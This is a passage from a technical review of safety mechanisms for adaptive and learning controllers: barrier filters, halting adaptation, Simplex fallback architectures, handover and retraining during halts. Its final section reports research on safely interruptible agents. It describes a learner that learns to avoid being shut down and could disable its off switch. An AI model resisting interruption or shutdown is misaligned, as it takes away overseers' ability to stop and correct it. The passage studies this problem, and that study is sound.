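The guaranteed entry time for the first and third controllers was 2.32 seconds. The adaptive controller entered sooner than the one that knew the parameter, presumably because its margin made it apply stronger control. In the run from outside, the second controller's state was bounded but unsafe. Its distance from the goal levelled off, and it ended about 2.75 from the centre of the disc.

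Dorsey and colleagues conclude that omitting the margin makes the controller unsafe. Their comparison does not show this, because the unsafe controller lacked both the margin and adaptation. Testing an adaptive controller without a margin and a fixed estimate with one would separate the two causes. By their own theorem, a fixed estimate with a margin based on β₀ would be safe whenever the actuators are strong enough, so adaptation mainly allows a smaller margin. Autenrieb and Annaswamy's missile and obstacle runs are better evidence that adaptation alone may be too slow, because both controllers they compared were adaptive.

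### What the guarantees assume

None of the three designs allows for the disturbances that caused parameter drift. In the method of Dorsey and colleagues, the effect is the reverse of drift and no less dangerous. The formula lowers β after every prediction error, as if the error showed that the estimate had improved. With their values, Γ = 5 and β₀ = 2, sensor noise that keeps the prediction error at a root-mean-square value of 0.1 would bring β to zero after 40 seconds, even if the estimate had not improved. The controller would then run without a margin while certified as not needing one. A dead zone in the formula would help, but the designer would have to know how large the noise can be.

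All three designs also assume that the controller measures the whole state. If the sensors measure only part of it, an observer has to estimate the rest, and the design needs a margin for the observer's errors too. Fisher and colleagues leave this case for future work. The parameters must be constant and lie either within a known range or within a known distance of the first estimate. A range that is too narrow makes the margin too small without any sign of trouble, and one that is too wide keeps the plant needlessly far from its limit.

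Autenrieb, Fisher and their co-authors also require the uncertainty to be matched, meaning that it acts on the plant at the same point as the command, so a suitable command could cancel it. The running example satisfies this until the actuator lags are added. Then the uncertain term still acts on x directly, but the command arrives late. Lopez and Slotine handle unmatched uncertainty by raising the adaptation rate whenever a change in the estimate would reduce h, which brings back the danger of fast adaptation on a plant with neglected lags. Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, deal with fast actuators explicitly. They prove that, with a suitable margin and a fast enough actuator, the slow part of the plant can leave its safe set by at most an amount proportional to the ratio of the two time scales. An engineer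 who knows the constant of proportionality can allow for this by setting the limit lower.

A barrier condition is useful only if the actuators can meet it. If the command in the running example cannot exceed 1 in size, no controller can hold x at 1.2, because the plant pushes x upward at a rate of 1.2 there and the command can cancel at most 1. The largest enforceable limit is therefore 1. Uncertainty about the plant lowers this limit further. If the coefficient may be as high as 1.5, the limit falls to 0.67.

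Dorsey and colleagues assume that a qualifying command always exists, and note that their margins require the most actuator effort at the start, when β is largest. Fisher and colleagues do not include actuator limits. Autenrieb and Annaswamy do, but their guarantee then holds only if the system starts within a certain region. In their missile simulation, the fin stayed well within its range, so that run did not test the limit. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, account for both parameter error and actuator limits. Their controller predicts where a previously certified backup controller would take the plant, widens the prediction by the certified parameter error, and allows only commands that leave the backup able to keep the plant safe within the actuators' limits.

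## When should adaptation be halted, and which part should stop?

Barrier methods leave adaptation running and restrict the command. A designer can also halt part of the controller when the data are misleading, a parameter looks wrong or the plant is in danger. The part to stop depends on the cause. Freezing the parameters protects them from misleading data but does not help with a broken sensor. Freezing them at the wrong moment also leaves the loop unstable.

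### Misleading data

Hägglund and Åström (2000) argue in *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms* that a controller should adapt only while its own control signal causes the variations in the measured output. They describe tests that stop adaptation when excitation is low, a disturbance has just occurred, the actuator saturates or the loop oscillates.

To detect low excitation, the controller can compute the matrix from the definition of persistent excitation over a recent window. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures the strength of the signals in their weakest direction, and adaptation stops when this eigenvalue falls below a threshold. Lavretsky's constant pair of signals (4, 4) gives eigenvalues of 32 and 0 over one second. Sensor noise of 0.05 on the first signal raises the smaller eigenvalue to about 0.001, so the threshold must be above the value that noise alone produces.

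A disturbance can pass this test, because it makes the signals vary too. *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops* (Hägglund, 1992) detects disturbances by integrating the absolute control error between zero crossings. Under good control the error is small and changes sign often, so the integral stays small. A sine wave of amplitude a and frequency ω contributes 2a/ω in each half-cycle. Hägglund sets the alarm limit at this value, with a = 0.5% and ω equal to the frequency at which the process lags by 180 degrees. An oscillation produces a series of alarms.

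Oscillations near that frequency are too fast for the controller to counteract and too slow for the process to filter out. Most adaptive controllers respond to them as if the loop gain were too high, and reduce it. Hägglund gives an example from a paper mill where this would not have helped, because the cause was a sticking valve. His formula for the period of such an oscillation is 2T(2/(KK_p) − 1), where K is the controller's gain, T its integral time and K_p the gain of the process. For the mill's values this gives 10 seconds, and the measured period was about 12. Halving K would lengthen the period to 24 seconds, but only valve maintenance can end the oscillation.

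Saturation is easier to detect, since the controller can compare the command it computed with the one the actuator delivered. Suppose the command in the running example cannot exceed 1 in size, and a shock pushes x to 0.95 while k is 2. The controller computes −1.9 and the actuator delivers −1. The actuator stays at its limit for 2.7 seconds, until x has fallen to 0.28. During that time k has no influence on the plant, but it still rises from 2 to 3.6. Stopping the updates while the two commands differ prevents this windup.

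### Suspicious parameters, predictions and sensors

A parameter that stays at its projection limit indicates either a long disturbance or a plant outside the range the designer assumed. Freezing it achieves nothing, because it has already stopped moving. If a baseline controller can hold the plant alone, removing the adaptive part of the command is a better response.

The designer can monitor a bound derived from the Lyapunov function, but not the function itself, because it contains the unknown ideal gain. In the undisturbed running example, |x| never exceeds 2.24, so a larger value would prove that some assumption is wrong. This alarm is never false, but it comes too late for a vessel that bursts at 1.2. An alarm on any growth in x would come early enough but would also go off in every normal run, since x grows until the gain reaches 1. Engineers therefore often monitor a residual, the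 difference between the measured output and a model's prediction.

A sensor fault undermines most of these tests at once. If the sensor in the running example sticks at 0.3, the adaptation law raises the gain by 0.09 per second indefinitely, and the command is −0.3k regardless of x. Freezing the gain makes the command constant, but the unstable plant still diverges. A second sensor reveals the fault when the two readings disagree, and a third lets the controller identify the faulty one by majority. The halt has to cover every controller that uses the faulty reading, including the fallback.

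| Trigger | How the controller computes it | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Low excitation | Smallest eigenvalue of the recent signal matrix | Parameter updates |
| Disturbance or oscillation | Absolute error integrated between zero crossings | Parameter updates |
| Saturation | Computed command minus delivered command | Parameter updates |
| Parameter at its limit | Time spent at the limit | Adaptive part of the command |
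| Large residual or state | Comparison with a prediction or a proven bound | The adaptive controller |
| Sensor fault | Disagreement between sensors, or between sensor and model | Every controller that uses the sensor |
| Edge of the recoverable set | Predicted state after the next control cycle | The adaptive controller |

### Missed and false alarms

Hägglund describes his limit as a compromise because a lower limit detects more disturbances but also gives more false alarms. Even rare errors add up when a controller tests itself continually. With 100 tests a second and one false alarm per million tests, a false alarm occurs about every 2.8 hours.

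How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it stops. Hägglund designed his test for loops that already work reasonably well, and the running example shows what can happen in other loops. The loop with two actuator lags has a critical frequency of 8.9 radians per second, so with a = 0.005 the alarm limit is 0.0011. The run begins at x = 1, and the integral passes the limit after about a thousandth of a second. The error is large, but the controller needs it to raise its gain. If the alarm freezes the gain, k stays at about 0.001 and x grows almost as fast as with no controller.

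Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most false alarms caused by random noise, but it would also delay the halt. At ten tests a second, the two extra tests take 0.2 seconds, during which an uncontrolled x could grow by 22%.

### Why freezing is not safe by default

The Lyapunov proof in the running example depends on the gain continuing to move. Freezing removes the gain's contribution to V' and leaves

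V' = (1 − k)x²,

which is positive while k is below 1. If the gain freezes at 0.5, the plant obeys x' = 0.5x and the error doubles every 1.4 seconds. In the standard run x is 1.32 at that moment. With adaptation left on, x would have peaked at 1.41 and then decayed. With the gain frozen, it reaches 196 ten seconds later.

Freezing is therefore safe only if the frozen controller stabilises the plant by itself, and even that may not be enough. With a disturbance of 0.1, a gain frozen at 1.05 keeps the loop stable but leaves a steady offset of 2, above the limit of 1.2. The plant may also change after the freeze. If its coefficient rises from 1 to 3, the final gain of 2.41 no longer stabilises it.

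A designer who knows a range for the plant can check in advance which gains are safe to freeze. Suppose the coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the disturbance is at most 0.1, and the command passes through the two actuator lags. Any constant gain from 1.6 to 14.4 then stabilises every plant in the range and keeps the steady offset below 1.2. The controller can freeze its current gain if it lies in that interval. Otherwise, it can load a stored gain, such as 2.

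### A second model that decides when to adapt

A fixed threshold on the error, as in a dead zone, requires the designer to know how large the disturbances are. Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie (2007), in *Stability of Supervised Adaptive Control*, replace this threshold with a comparison between two models of the plant. Both models estimate the plant's parameters by recursive least squares from the same measurements, and limits on the gain matrix P prevent it from growing exponentially. The controller uses only the first model, while the second, the supervisor model, keeps adapting and serves as a benchmark.

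At each step both models predict the output. The controller's model updates only if

e_C² ≥ ε·e_S²,

where e_C is its prediction error and e_S is that of the supervisor model. Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie typically set ε between 2 and 5, and a smaller value gives more frequent updates. With ε = 4, the controller's model has to be wrong by at least twice as much as the supervisor model before it changes. If noise gives both an error of 0.05, nothing happens. If the plant changes and the supervisor model learns the change first, the errors separate and the update begins. The noise level thus sets the threshold automatically.

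Dozal-Mejorada and Ydstie prove that the plant's input and output stay bounded. They assume that the disturbances are bounded, the true parameters lie in a known convex set, the controller stabilises its own estimated model at every step, and the unmodelled dynamics are small enough. The theorem gives no figure for "small enough", and the paper only outlines how the proof extends from one model to two.

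The paper presents the method as an alternative to projection, leakage and dead zones. However, bounded signals can still burst, and the evidence that the method prevents drift and bursts comes from simulations and experiments in a companion paper. The paper also recommends adding some leakage, which brings back some of leakage's drawbacks.

Tsakalis's construction suggests a case in which the comparison would fail. His disturbance perfectly imitates a wrong set of parameters. The supervisor model would learn that set and its error would go to zero, so the test would turn adaptation on and the controller's model would learn the same wrong parameters.

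### An override rule that can leave adaptation off

A freezing rule can also fail by never letting adaptation start. *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints* (Lyu, Krstic and colleagues, 2025) studies a nominal controller that pursues the task and an override controller that protects a safety limit. In this setting the output must stay above a boundary and a larger command is safer, so the plant always receives the larger of the two commands.

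The override controller depends on estimated parameters. In the first version of the method, the estimator models the plant as it behaves under the override command, so its equations don't apply while the nominal command is in use. Lyu and colleagues therefore freeze the estimate whenever the nominal command is larger than the override command. In one simulation, the estimate did not change for the first 0.8 time units and then converged to the true value.

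In a second simulation, the output had to stay above 1.5, but the nominal controller steered it towards 0.5. With a poor initial estimate, the override controller's command was also unsafe, and it was smaller than the nominal command. The rule therefore selected the nominal command and froze the estimate, so the estimate never improved and the system kept executing an unsafe command.

The running example can fail in the same way. Let the limit be x ≤ 1.2 and let k be the estimate of the plant's coefficient, whose true value is 1. A barrier filter with h = 1.2 − x and α = 0.5 allows any command up to

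−kx + 0.5(1.2 − x).

Suppose the estimate k starts at 0 and the nominal command is −0.5x. The filter then allows commands up to 0.6 − 0.5x, which is always 0.6 above the nominal command. The filter therefore never intervenes, and the estimate stays frozen at 0 while x grows exponentially past every limit. With the correct estimate, the filter would have intervened at x = 0.6.

One remedy Lyu and colleagues mention is to choose initial values that make the override command the safer one at the start, but this restricts the designer. Their other remedy is an estimator that predicts the plant's motion from the command the plant actually receives. It can learn under either controller and never needs to be frozen. In their simulations it worked even from the poor initial estimate, though a high adaptation rate could make the estimate oscillate and increase the violation of the limit.

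The theorem's bound on the violation grows with the initial estimation error, and the designer can reduce it by tuning. But the theorem assumes that the override controller remains in control and keeps updating its estimate, so the bound does not apply while the estimate is frozen.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole adaptive controller when the plant is in danger. Engineers developed it so that they could upgrade control software while a plant was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process that coats surfaces with thin films. It has three components:

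- an advanced controller, which may adapt or contain a neural network and which nobody has verified;
- a fallback controller, simple enough to verify;
- decision logic, which chooses the controller that commands the plant.

The decision logic relies on the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of safe states. In the running example, suppose the safety limit is 1.2 and the largest command is 1. The fallback controller is u = −2x, cut off at ±1, and it brings the plant back to zero from any x below 1. At x = 1.1 the plant is still safe, but even the full opposing command of −1 leaves x growing at a rate of 0.1, and x passes 1.2 after 0.69 seconds. Decision logic that waited until x was close to 1.2 would always switch too late.

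The logic predicts the state one control cycle ahead so that it can switch in time. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and x is 0.85. If the advanced controller proposes u = 0, x will be 0.94 at the end of the cycle, and the logic accepts the command. If it proposes u = 1, x will be 1.04, so the logic uses the fallback's command for that cycle instead. Every accepted command leaves the plant in the recoverable set, and the fallback keeps it there, so the plant stays in the set whatever the advanced controller proposes.

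The set has to describe the real machine, including its actuators. With the two 0.1-second lags, recovery is possible only from x below 0.83 if the actuator is at rest, and only from x below 0.65 if it is pushing the wrong way at full strength. Uncertainty about the plant also shrinks the set, just as it lowers the limit a barrier filter can enforce.

Relying on a fallback is awkward in adaptive control, which engineers choose because they don't know the plant well. The fallback has to work for every plant in the assumed range, and if one exists, adaptation improves performance but isn't needed for safety. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses changes in the plant with an uncertainty monitor, which can trigger the switch to the fallback in addition to the usual test of the state.

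### Recoverable sets that grow during use

A set that is too large is unsafe, and one that is too small causes needless switches. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small verified set and enlarge it during operation. "Adaptive" in the title refers to this set and the fallback, while the advanced controller can be of any kind.

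Before operation, a program computes every state that the plant can ever reach under the fallback controller from some initial region. If all of these states are safe, they form the first recoverable set. Whenever the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the set, the program tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new states. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the set. If not, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and builds the patch into the fallback controller.

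In one example, a variable must stay between −3 and 8. The first verified set runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller's command would move the variable to 4, the program proves that the fallback can return from there and extends the set to 4. Starting from 6, the fallback would have continued upwards past 8, so the program adds a patch of two "down" commands, which extends the set to 6. Another repair extends it to 8.

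In a larger test, Maderbacher and colleagues simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The program needed many proofs in the first lap and about 40 in each later lap. On a desktop computer, after an initial computation of 20 minutes, checking a command took about 10 milliseconds and extending the set took less than a second. Searching for patches was much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours on one circuit and 18 on the other, so they recommend running the search in a simulator before the system enters service.

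Each proof covers a margin around the new state. Widening this margin from 0.25 to 1 reduced the number of extensions over 7.5 laps from 2,945 to 803. It also raised the number of fallback interventions from 123 to 268, because proofs covering the wider margin succeeded less often. The extra interventions are in effect false alarms, which the designer accepts in exchange for less computation.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the computationally demanding proofs beforehand for many separate operating conditions. During operation, the decision logic combines the results that currently apply and can also choose among several fallback controllers. They tested the method on a path-following wheeled robot, in simulation and on hardware. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average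 and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

Simplex can chatter, although Jäger and colleagues prefer it to barrier filters partly because filters can chatter near the safety limit. In a simulation by Maderbacher and colleagues, an advanced controller kept filling two water tanks, and when they were nearly full, command switched rapidly between it and the fallback. Preventing this requires a rule for returning command to the advanced controller, which the next section covers.

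Simplex also doesn't make the fallback independent of the controller it replaces. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and communication among the things a safety case must still cover. The safety case must also show that the decision logic detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the plant in its safe set. In the stuck-sensor example, both controllers would compute their commands from the same false reading of 0.3, and the decision logic would detect no danger.

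### Plants with no safe "off"

For the simulated racing car, the fallback steers to the centre of the track and stops. This is easy to verify because a stationary car stays on the track indefinitely, and easier still because the simulated car's speed can change instantly. A real car braking from 50 metres per second at 10 metres per second squared travels 125 metres before it stops, so its recoverable set would be much smaller.

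Many industrial processes have a comparable safe state, but reaching it can take time and further control. Operators who shut off the feed to a chemical reactor may still have to cool the mixture while it reacts. Even the water tanks have no completely safe "off" state. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but the specification also requires the second tank to refill to 0.3 metres within 30 time units whenever it falls below 0.12. When the advanced controller kept the inlet shut, the fallback had to open it periodically.

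An aircraft in flight and a balancing robot have no safe off state. If a robot's mass is one metre above its axle and its wheels lock while it leans by one degree, it will lean by ten degrees about a second later. For such machines, a stop command has to hand control to a fallback controller that works for as long as the machine needs control, and any legal requirement for a stop function has to allow for this.

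If a component fails, the remaining controllers may not be able to recover from every state. For a polyethylene reactor, Christofides and co-authors at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared several control configurations, each using different actuators, and calculated the region in which each one stabilises the reactor. After a fault, these regions determine which configuration the controller activates.

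The fallback's recovery time also matters, and Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing fallback designs for setting no deadline for it. In the running example without lags, the fallback takes 3.9 seconds to bring x from 0.99 down to 0.5, and 6.2 seconds from 0.999. A disturbance during that time could push the plant out of the recoverable set, so the decision logic should switch to the fallback some distance before the edge.

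People are usually too slow to make this switch themselves. If the controller in the running example turns off at x = 0.5, x passes 1 after 0.69 seconds, and no controller can then bring it back. If it turns off at x = 0.1, an operator would have 2.3 seconds to notice the failure, identify it and start the fallback.

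## What must hold before adaptation resumes?

A fallback controller can return the plant to a safe state within seconds, but the adaptive controller may still be unfit to take over. Its parameters may have changed during the halt, or its command may differ from the one the actuator is receiving. A change in the parameters is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the plant until the handover.

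### Windup during a halt

Suppose a constant disturbance of 0.1 acts on the running example, and k is 2.4 when a fallback controller with a gain of 3 takes over. The plant settles at x = 0.1/(3 − 1) = 0.05, with a command of −0.15. If the adaptation law is still running, it increases k at a rate of x² = 0.0025 per second, or 9 per hour.

While the adaptive controller was in control, the gain k took 33 hours to reach 16.2, the stability limit with two actuator lags, because the error shrank as k rose. During the halt, k does not affect x, so the error stays at 0.05 and k passes 16.2 after about an hour and a half.

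After two hours, k is about 20. Handing control back makes the command jump from −0.15 to about −1.0, and the loop immediately becomes unstable. The operator could not have foreseen this from the record of x during the halt.

Not every bound built into the adaptation law helps here. The dead zone of 0.02 from the earlier comparison doesn't, because the error stays outside it; that width suits a loop in which adaptation reduces the error. Projection limits k to 10. Leakage with σ = 0.001 works best, because it balances the effect of the constant error at k = 0.0025/0.001 = 2.5.

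### Hold, reset or re-estimate

The simplest remedy is to hold k at its last value from before the halt. When the controller resumes, k is still 2.4 and the command is −0.12, close to the fallback's. But if the designer halted the controller because k had drifted to 15, holding k keeps that faulty value.

Resetting k to a stored value avoids this. As the previous section showed, gains from 1.6 to 14.4 suit every plant in an assumed range, so a stored gain of 2 would be safe for any of them. However, a reset discards what the controller has learned. If the plant's coefficient has risen to 2.5, the fallback gain of 3 still stabilises it, but after a reset to 2 the error grows until adaptation has raised the gain again.

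Data recorded during the halt contain little information for re-estimating the parameters if the plant was well controlled, because its state and input barely changed. For example, the steady values x = 0.05 and u = −0.15 fit a coefficient of 1 with a disturbance of 0.1 as well as they fit a coefficient of 3 with no disturbance. The fallback has to add a small test signal to its command to distinguish the two cases.

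*Indirect Adaptive Optimal Control in the Presence of Input Saturation* (2023) first uses an adaptive controller to stabilise the plant and estimate its parameters. Once the estimates have converged, it switches to model predictive control, which uses the estimated model to choose the best sequence of future commands. The performance loss relative to the true optimum is proportional to the remaining parameter error. A designer could therefore calculate the largest parameter error that keeps the loss acceptable, and switch once the estimation error is that small. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation on an unstable plant with two inputs.

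### Bumpless transfer

Even with good parameters, two controllers rarely compute the same command at handover. Bumpless transfer makes the new controller start from the command the actuator is already receiving. If the new controller contains an integrator, the designer can do this by setting the integrator's stored value. Suppose the controller computes u = −2x − z, where z is that value. If x = 0.05 and the actuator is receiving −0.15 at handover, z should start at 0.05.

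The gain in the running example has no such stored value in its command, so the designer adds an offset that fades:

u = −kx + b·e^(−t/τ),

where b is the fallback's command minus −kx at the handover, and τ is the time over which the offset fades. For k = 2.4 the offset starts at only −0.03. For k = 20 it starts at 0.85 and removes the jump just as completely, but the loop is still unstable. A smooth handover is therefore no evidence that the parameters are sound.

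The designer also has to reset the reference model to the plant's current state. If the model has reached a roll rate of 10 degrees per second while the fallback held the aircraft at 2, the adaptation law will receive a tracking error of −8. It will then adjust the gains to remove an error the gains did not cause.

### Pseudo-control hedging

Holding the parameters prevents windup but also stops learning. Johnson and Calise's 2007 patent, *Adaptive Control System Having Hedge Unit and Related Apparatus and Methods*, describes a way to continue adapting while the plant receives a different command from the one the controller requested. A hedge unit predicts the plant's response twice, once for the requested command and once for the command actually delivered. It subtracts the difference from the reference model, which then falls behind by as much as the plant does. This removes the effect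 of the substitution from the tracking error, so the adaptation law doesn't respond to it. The method is called pseudo-control hedging because the controller's request is a desired acceleration, known as the pseudo-control.

The original purpose was to handle actuator limits. In the patent's example, the controller requests 25 degrees from a control surface that can move only 21 degrees either way, and a conservative limit cuts the command to 20. Johnson and Calise also cover actuators that move too slowly or only in steps, sensor delays, and a human operator who sees the requested command on a display and gives their own command. That last case is close to a halt, since the operator controls the plant while the adaptive controller only monitors it.

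To see why it works, add a reference model x_m' = −x_m to the undisturbed running example. Let the tracking error be e = x − x_m and the adaptation law k' = e·x. During a halt the actuator delivers some command v in place of −kx. The hedge signal is the difference h = −kx − v, and the hedged model is

x_m' = −x_m − h.

Subtracting this from the plant equation x' = x + v gives

e' = −e + (2 − k)x.

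The delivered command v cancels, so V = e²/2 + (k − 2)²/2 has derivative V' = −e² whichever controller issues the command. Therefore e and k stay bounded throughout the halt.

With the disturbance of 0.1 and the fallback gain of 3, k now settles at 4, covering 63% of the distance to that value in about seven minutes. At x = 0.05, this gain produces a command of −0.2, which together with the disturbance would make x fall at exactly the rate the unhedged model specifies.

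| During a two-hour halt | Gain on return | Command on return |
|---|---|---|
| Original law keeps running | 20.4 | −1.02 |
| Dead zone, ε = 0.02 | 20.4 | −1.02 |
| Projection at 10 | 10 | −0.50 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | 2.5 | −0.13 |
| Parameters held | 2.4 | −0.12 |
| Hedging | 4.0 | −0.20 |

Hedging protects the parameters but does not keep the plant safe, which remains the responsibility of whoever controls it. If the actuator delivers nothing, x grows exponentially and the hedged model grows with it, so the tracking error can stay small. Any proof that the plant stays bounded needs a further condition on the starting state or the actuator. *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* gives a theorem that all signals stay bounded when the adaptive part is a neural network with one hidden layer. It also notes that the method requires an estimate of the actuator's position,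 although the adaptation law can correct for errors in that estimate.

*Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proves that solutions stay bounded for a design that handles limits on how fast an actuator can move as well as how far. The design places a filter in the command path and modifies the adaptation laws to account for both limits. The paper tests it in three simulations with nonlinear aircraft models.

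### Switching between two stable controllers

Suppose the parameters are good and the handover is smooth. Frequent switching can still destabilise the plant, even if each controller would stabilise it alone. The running example has too few variables to show this, but a mass on a spring can. Let its position p obey

p'' + 0.5p' + Kp = 0,

where controller A acts like a soft spring with K = 1 and controller B like a stiff one with K = 3.8. Under either controller the oscillation shrinks by 63% in four seconds. Now use A whenever the mass moves away from the centre and B whenever it moves back. The soft spring lets the mass travel far, and the stiff one then returns it at high speed. Each trip out and back takes 2.2 seconds and ends with the mass moving 11% faster than before. After a minute the swings are about 18 times as large.

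The usual safeguard is a minimum time between switches, the dwell time. Write w for the velocity. The Lyapunov functions for the two controllers are

V_A = w² + 0.5pw + p² and V_B = w² + 0.5pw + 3.8p².

Each falls at a rate of r = 0.5 per second while its own controller is in use. At a switch, the relevant function changes from one to the other, and its value can rise by a factor of at most m = 4. If the plant then stays with the new controller for a time τ, the value falls by a factor of e^(−rτ). The fall outweighs the rise if

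τ > ln(m)/r,

which here is 2.8 seconds. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that the average time between switches is enough. Their condition allows at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, so a few quick switches are acceptable if longer intervals make up for them. But three quick switches could in principle raise the value 64-fold before it begins to fall, and a plant close to a safety limit might not survive that.

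The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example only the switch from A to B can raise the value, so an average of 1.4 seconds between switches would be enough. The destabilising pattern above switches more often, every 1.1 seconds.

An adaptive controller usually has no rate r to put into the formula. In the running example, V' = −x², so V barely decreases once x is small, even if the parameter error is still large. A designer can apply the condition to frozen gains, or show that the signals vary enough to make the parameter error decay too.

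Hysteresis produces a dwell time without a timer. The decision logic uses one threshold to take control away from the adaptive controller and a stricter one to return it. In the Simplex example without lags, the fallback might take over at x = 0.99 and hand back control at x = 0.5, which it needs 3.9 seconds to reach. Even if the advanced controller then pushes x toward the edge of the recoverable set at full strength, x takes another 0.3 seconds to get there, so a full cycle lasts at least about four seconds. The margin ε in Stefanovic and Safonov's switching method provides the same kind of hysteresis for costs. In both cases, the gap has to be wider than the noise, or a noisy measurement will cross both thresholds.

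### Retraining during the halt

A controller that returns unchanged is likely to repeat the command that caused the halt. In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) automated the return and used the halt to correct the controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. This training rewards or penalises the controller's actions and adjusts its parameters to increase the reward.

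The network's parameters change only while the fallback controls the plant, which is the opposite of the usual arrangement. At each step of the halt, the network proposes a command in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode. A simulator predicts where this command would have taken the plant, and the training program scores the result, with a large penalty if the plant would have left the recoverable set. As in hedging, the update depends on what the network's own command would have done, so the fallback's behaviour doesn't distort it.

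Phan and colleagues tested the value of the penalty on an inverted pendulum, training controllers with two learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, a safety filter replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the rejected action and its penalty, and the training run ended safely. From 1,000 random starts, the filtered controllers took an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised controllers completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Replacing a learner's unrecoverable actions without penalising them can therefore leave it dependent on the filter.

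They propose two conditions for switching back. The first is met if simulating the network and the plant for a fixed number of steps produces no new handover. The second is met if the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. The rover in their first case study uses the second condition and has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the fallback takes over when the nearest obstacle would be within 0.41 metres. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The difference is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps.

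Phan and colleagues point out that the condition for switching back doesn't affect safety, because the decision logic still checks every command afterwards. This holds as long as the recoverable set is correct for the real plant. A poor condition would cause needless switching but no collision.

The rover ran from 10,000 random starts in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback intervened in 456 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, each of which gave one update. A later test ran the network from 1,000 starts without any protection.

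| Updates during halts | Unrecoverable actions | Out of time | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, presumably because the halts occur mostly in situations the network handles badly. But after the first 20,000 updates, the average reward was lower than at the start and more runs ran out of time, although slightly more reached the target. A controller can therefore be safer after a halt but perform worse by some measures. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing.

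The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose can't be undone, so the fallback can only stop the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained one never did and earned 2.9 times the average reward. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions, since each intervention should have produced at least one update.

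Both results depend on the simulator that scores the shadow commands. If the halt occurred because the real plant had changed, a network trained on an outdated simulator would learn to control the old plant.

### A microgrid that retrains in milliseconds

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the method to a small power grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The plant ran in an industrial real-time simulator, and the solar inverter's voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller with a barrier function h to prove it safe. The neural network regained control when

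h ≥ nη·|h'|,

where η is the control period, 3.2 milliseconds, and n is a number the designer chooses. At its present rate of change, h would then stay non-negative for at least n more periods. The state also had to be at least n periods from the limits of its allowed range. Damare and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, since h' can change during those periods. A strict version would use the largest possible rate, but might keep the fallback in control longer than necessary.

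The trained network was good enough that ordinary runs never triggered a handover. To provoke one, 100,000 initial states were searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it issue an unrecoverable command. The search found 8, 6 and 5 such cases for three configurations of the grid. The network alone violated the voltage limit in all of them, while the combined system violated it in none. In the first configuration, the fallback kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 periods when n was 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

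Longer halts improved retraining. With n = 2, the retrained network still failed in some of the cases that had triggered a halt, but with n = 3 or 4 it passed them all. The network had been retrained on these same cases, so the result shows that it corrected known mistakes, but not whether a new search would find others.

The controller also had to finish learning before it took over. On an ordinary laptop, retraining ended on average 0.285 milliseconds after the condition for switching back was met. That is less than a tenth of a control period, but the decision logic should still check both that the plant is safe and that the update is complete.

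Damare and colleagues compared shadow-mode training with learning from the fallback's own actions and their observed results. The two worked about equally well, and learning from the fallback needs no simulator. Learning from the fallback's actions failed in the pendulum test, but the microgrid's network, unlike the pendulum's, also received a penalty for the command that caused the handover.

### Learning from being interrupted

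By design, the penalty trains the network to avoid being halted. This is useful when a halt means the plant was in danger, but harmful when people interrupt a learner for reasons unrelated to its performance.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, a trip outside is worth only about 0.5, and it learns to stay inside. A more capable learner might disable its off switch for the same reason.

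Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its behaviour converges to what would be best without any further interruptions. They model an interruption as a temporary change that an external signal makes to the learner's own behaviour, so that the interruption doesn't appear to be part of the environment.

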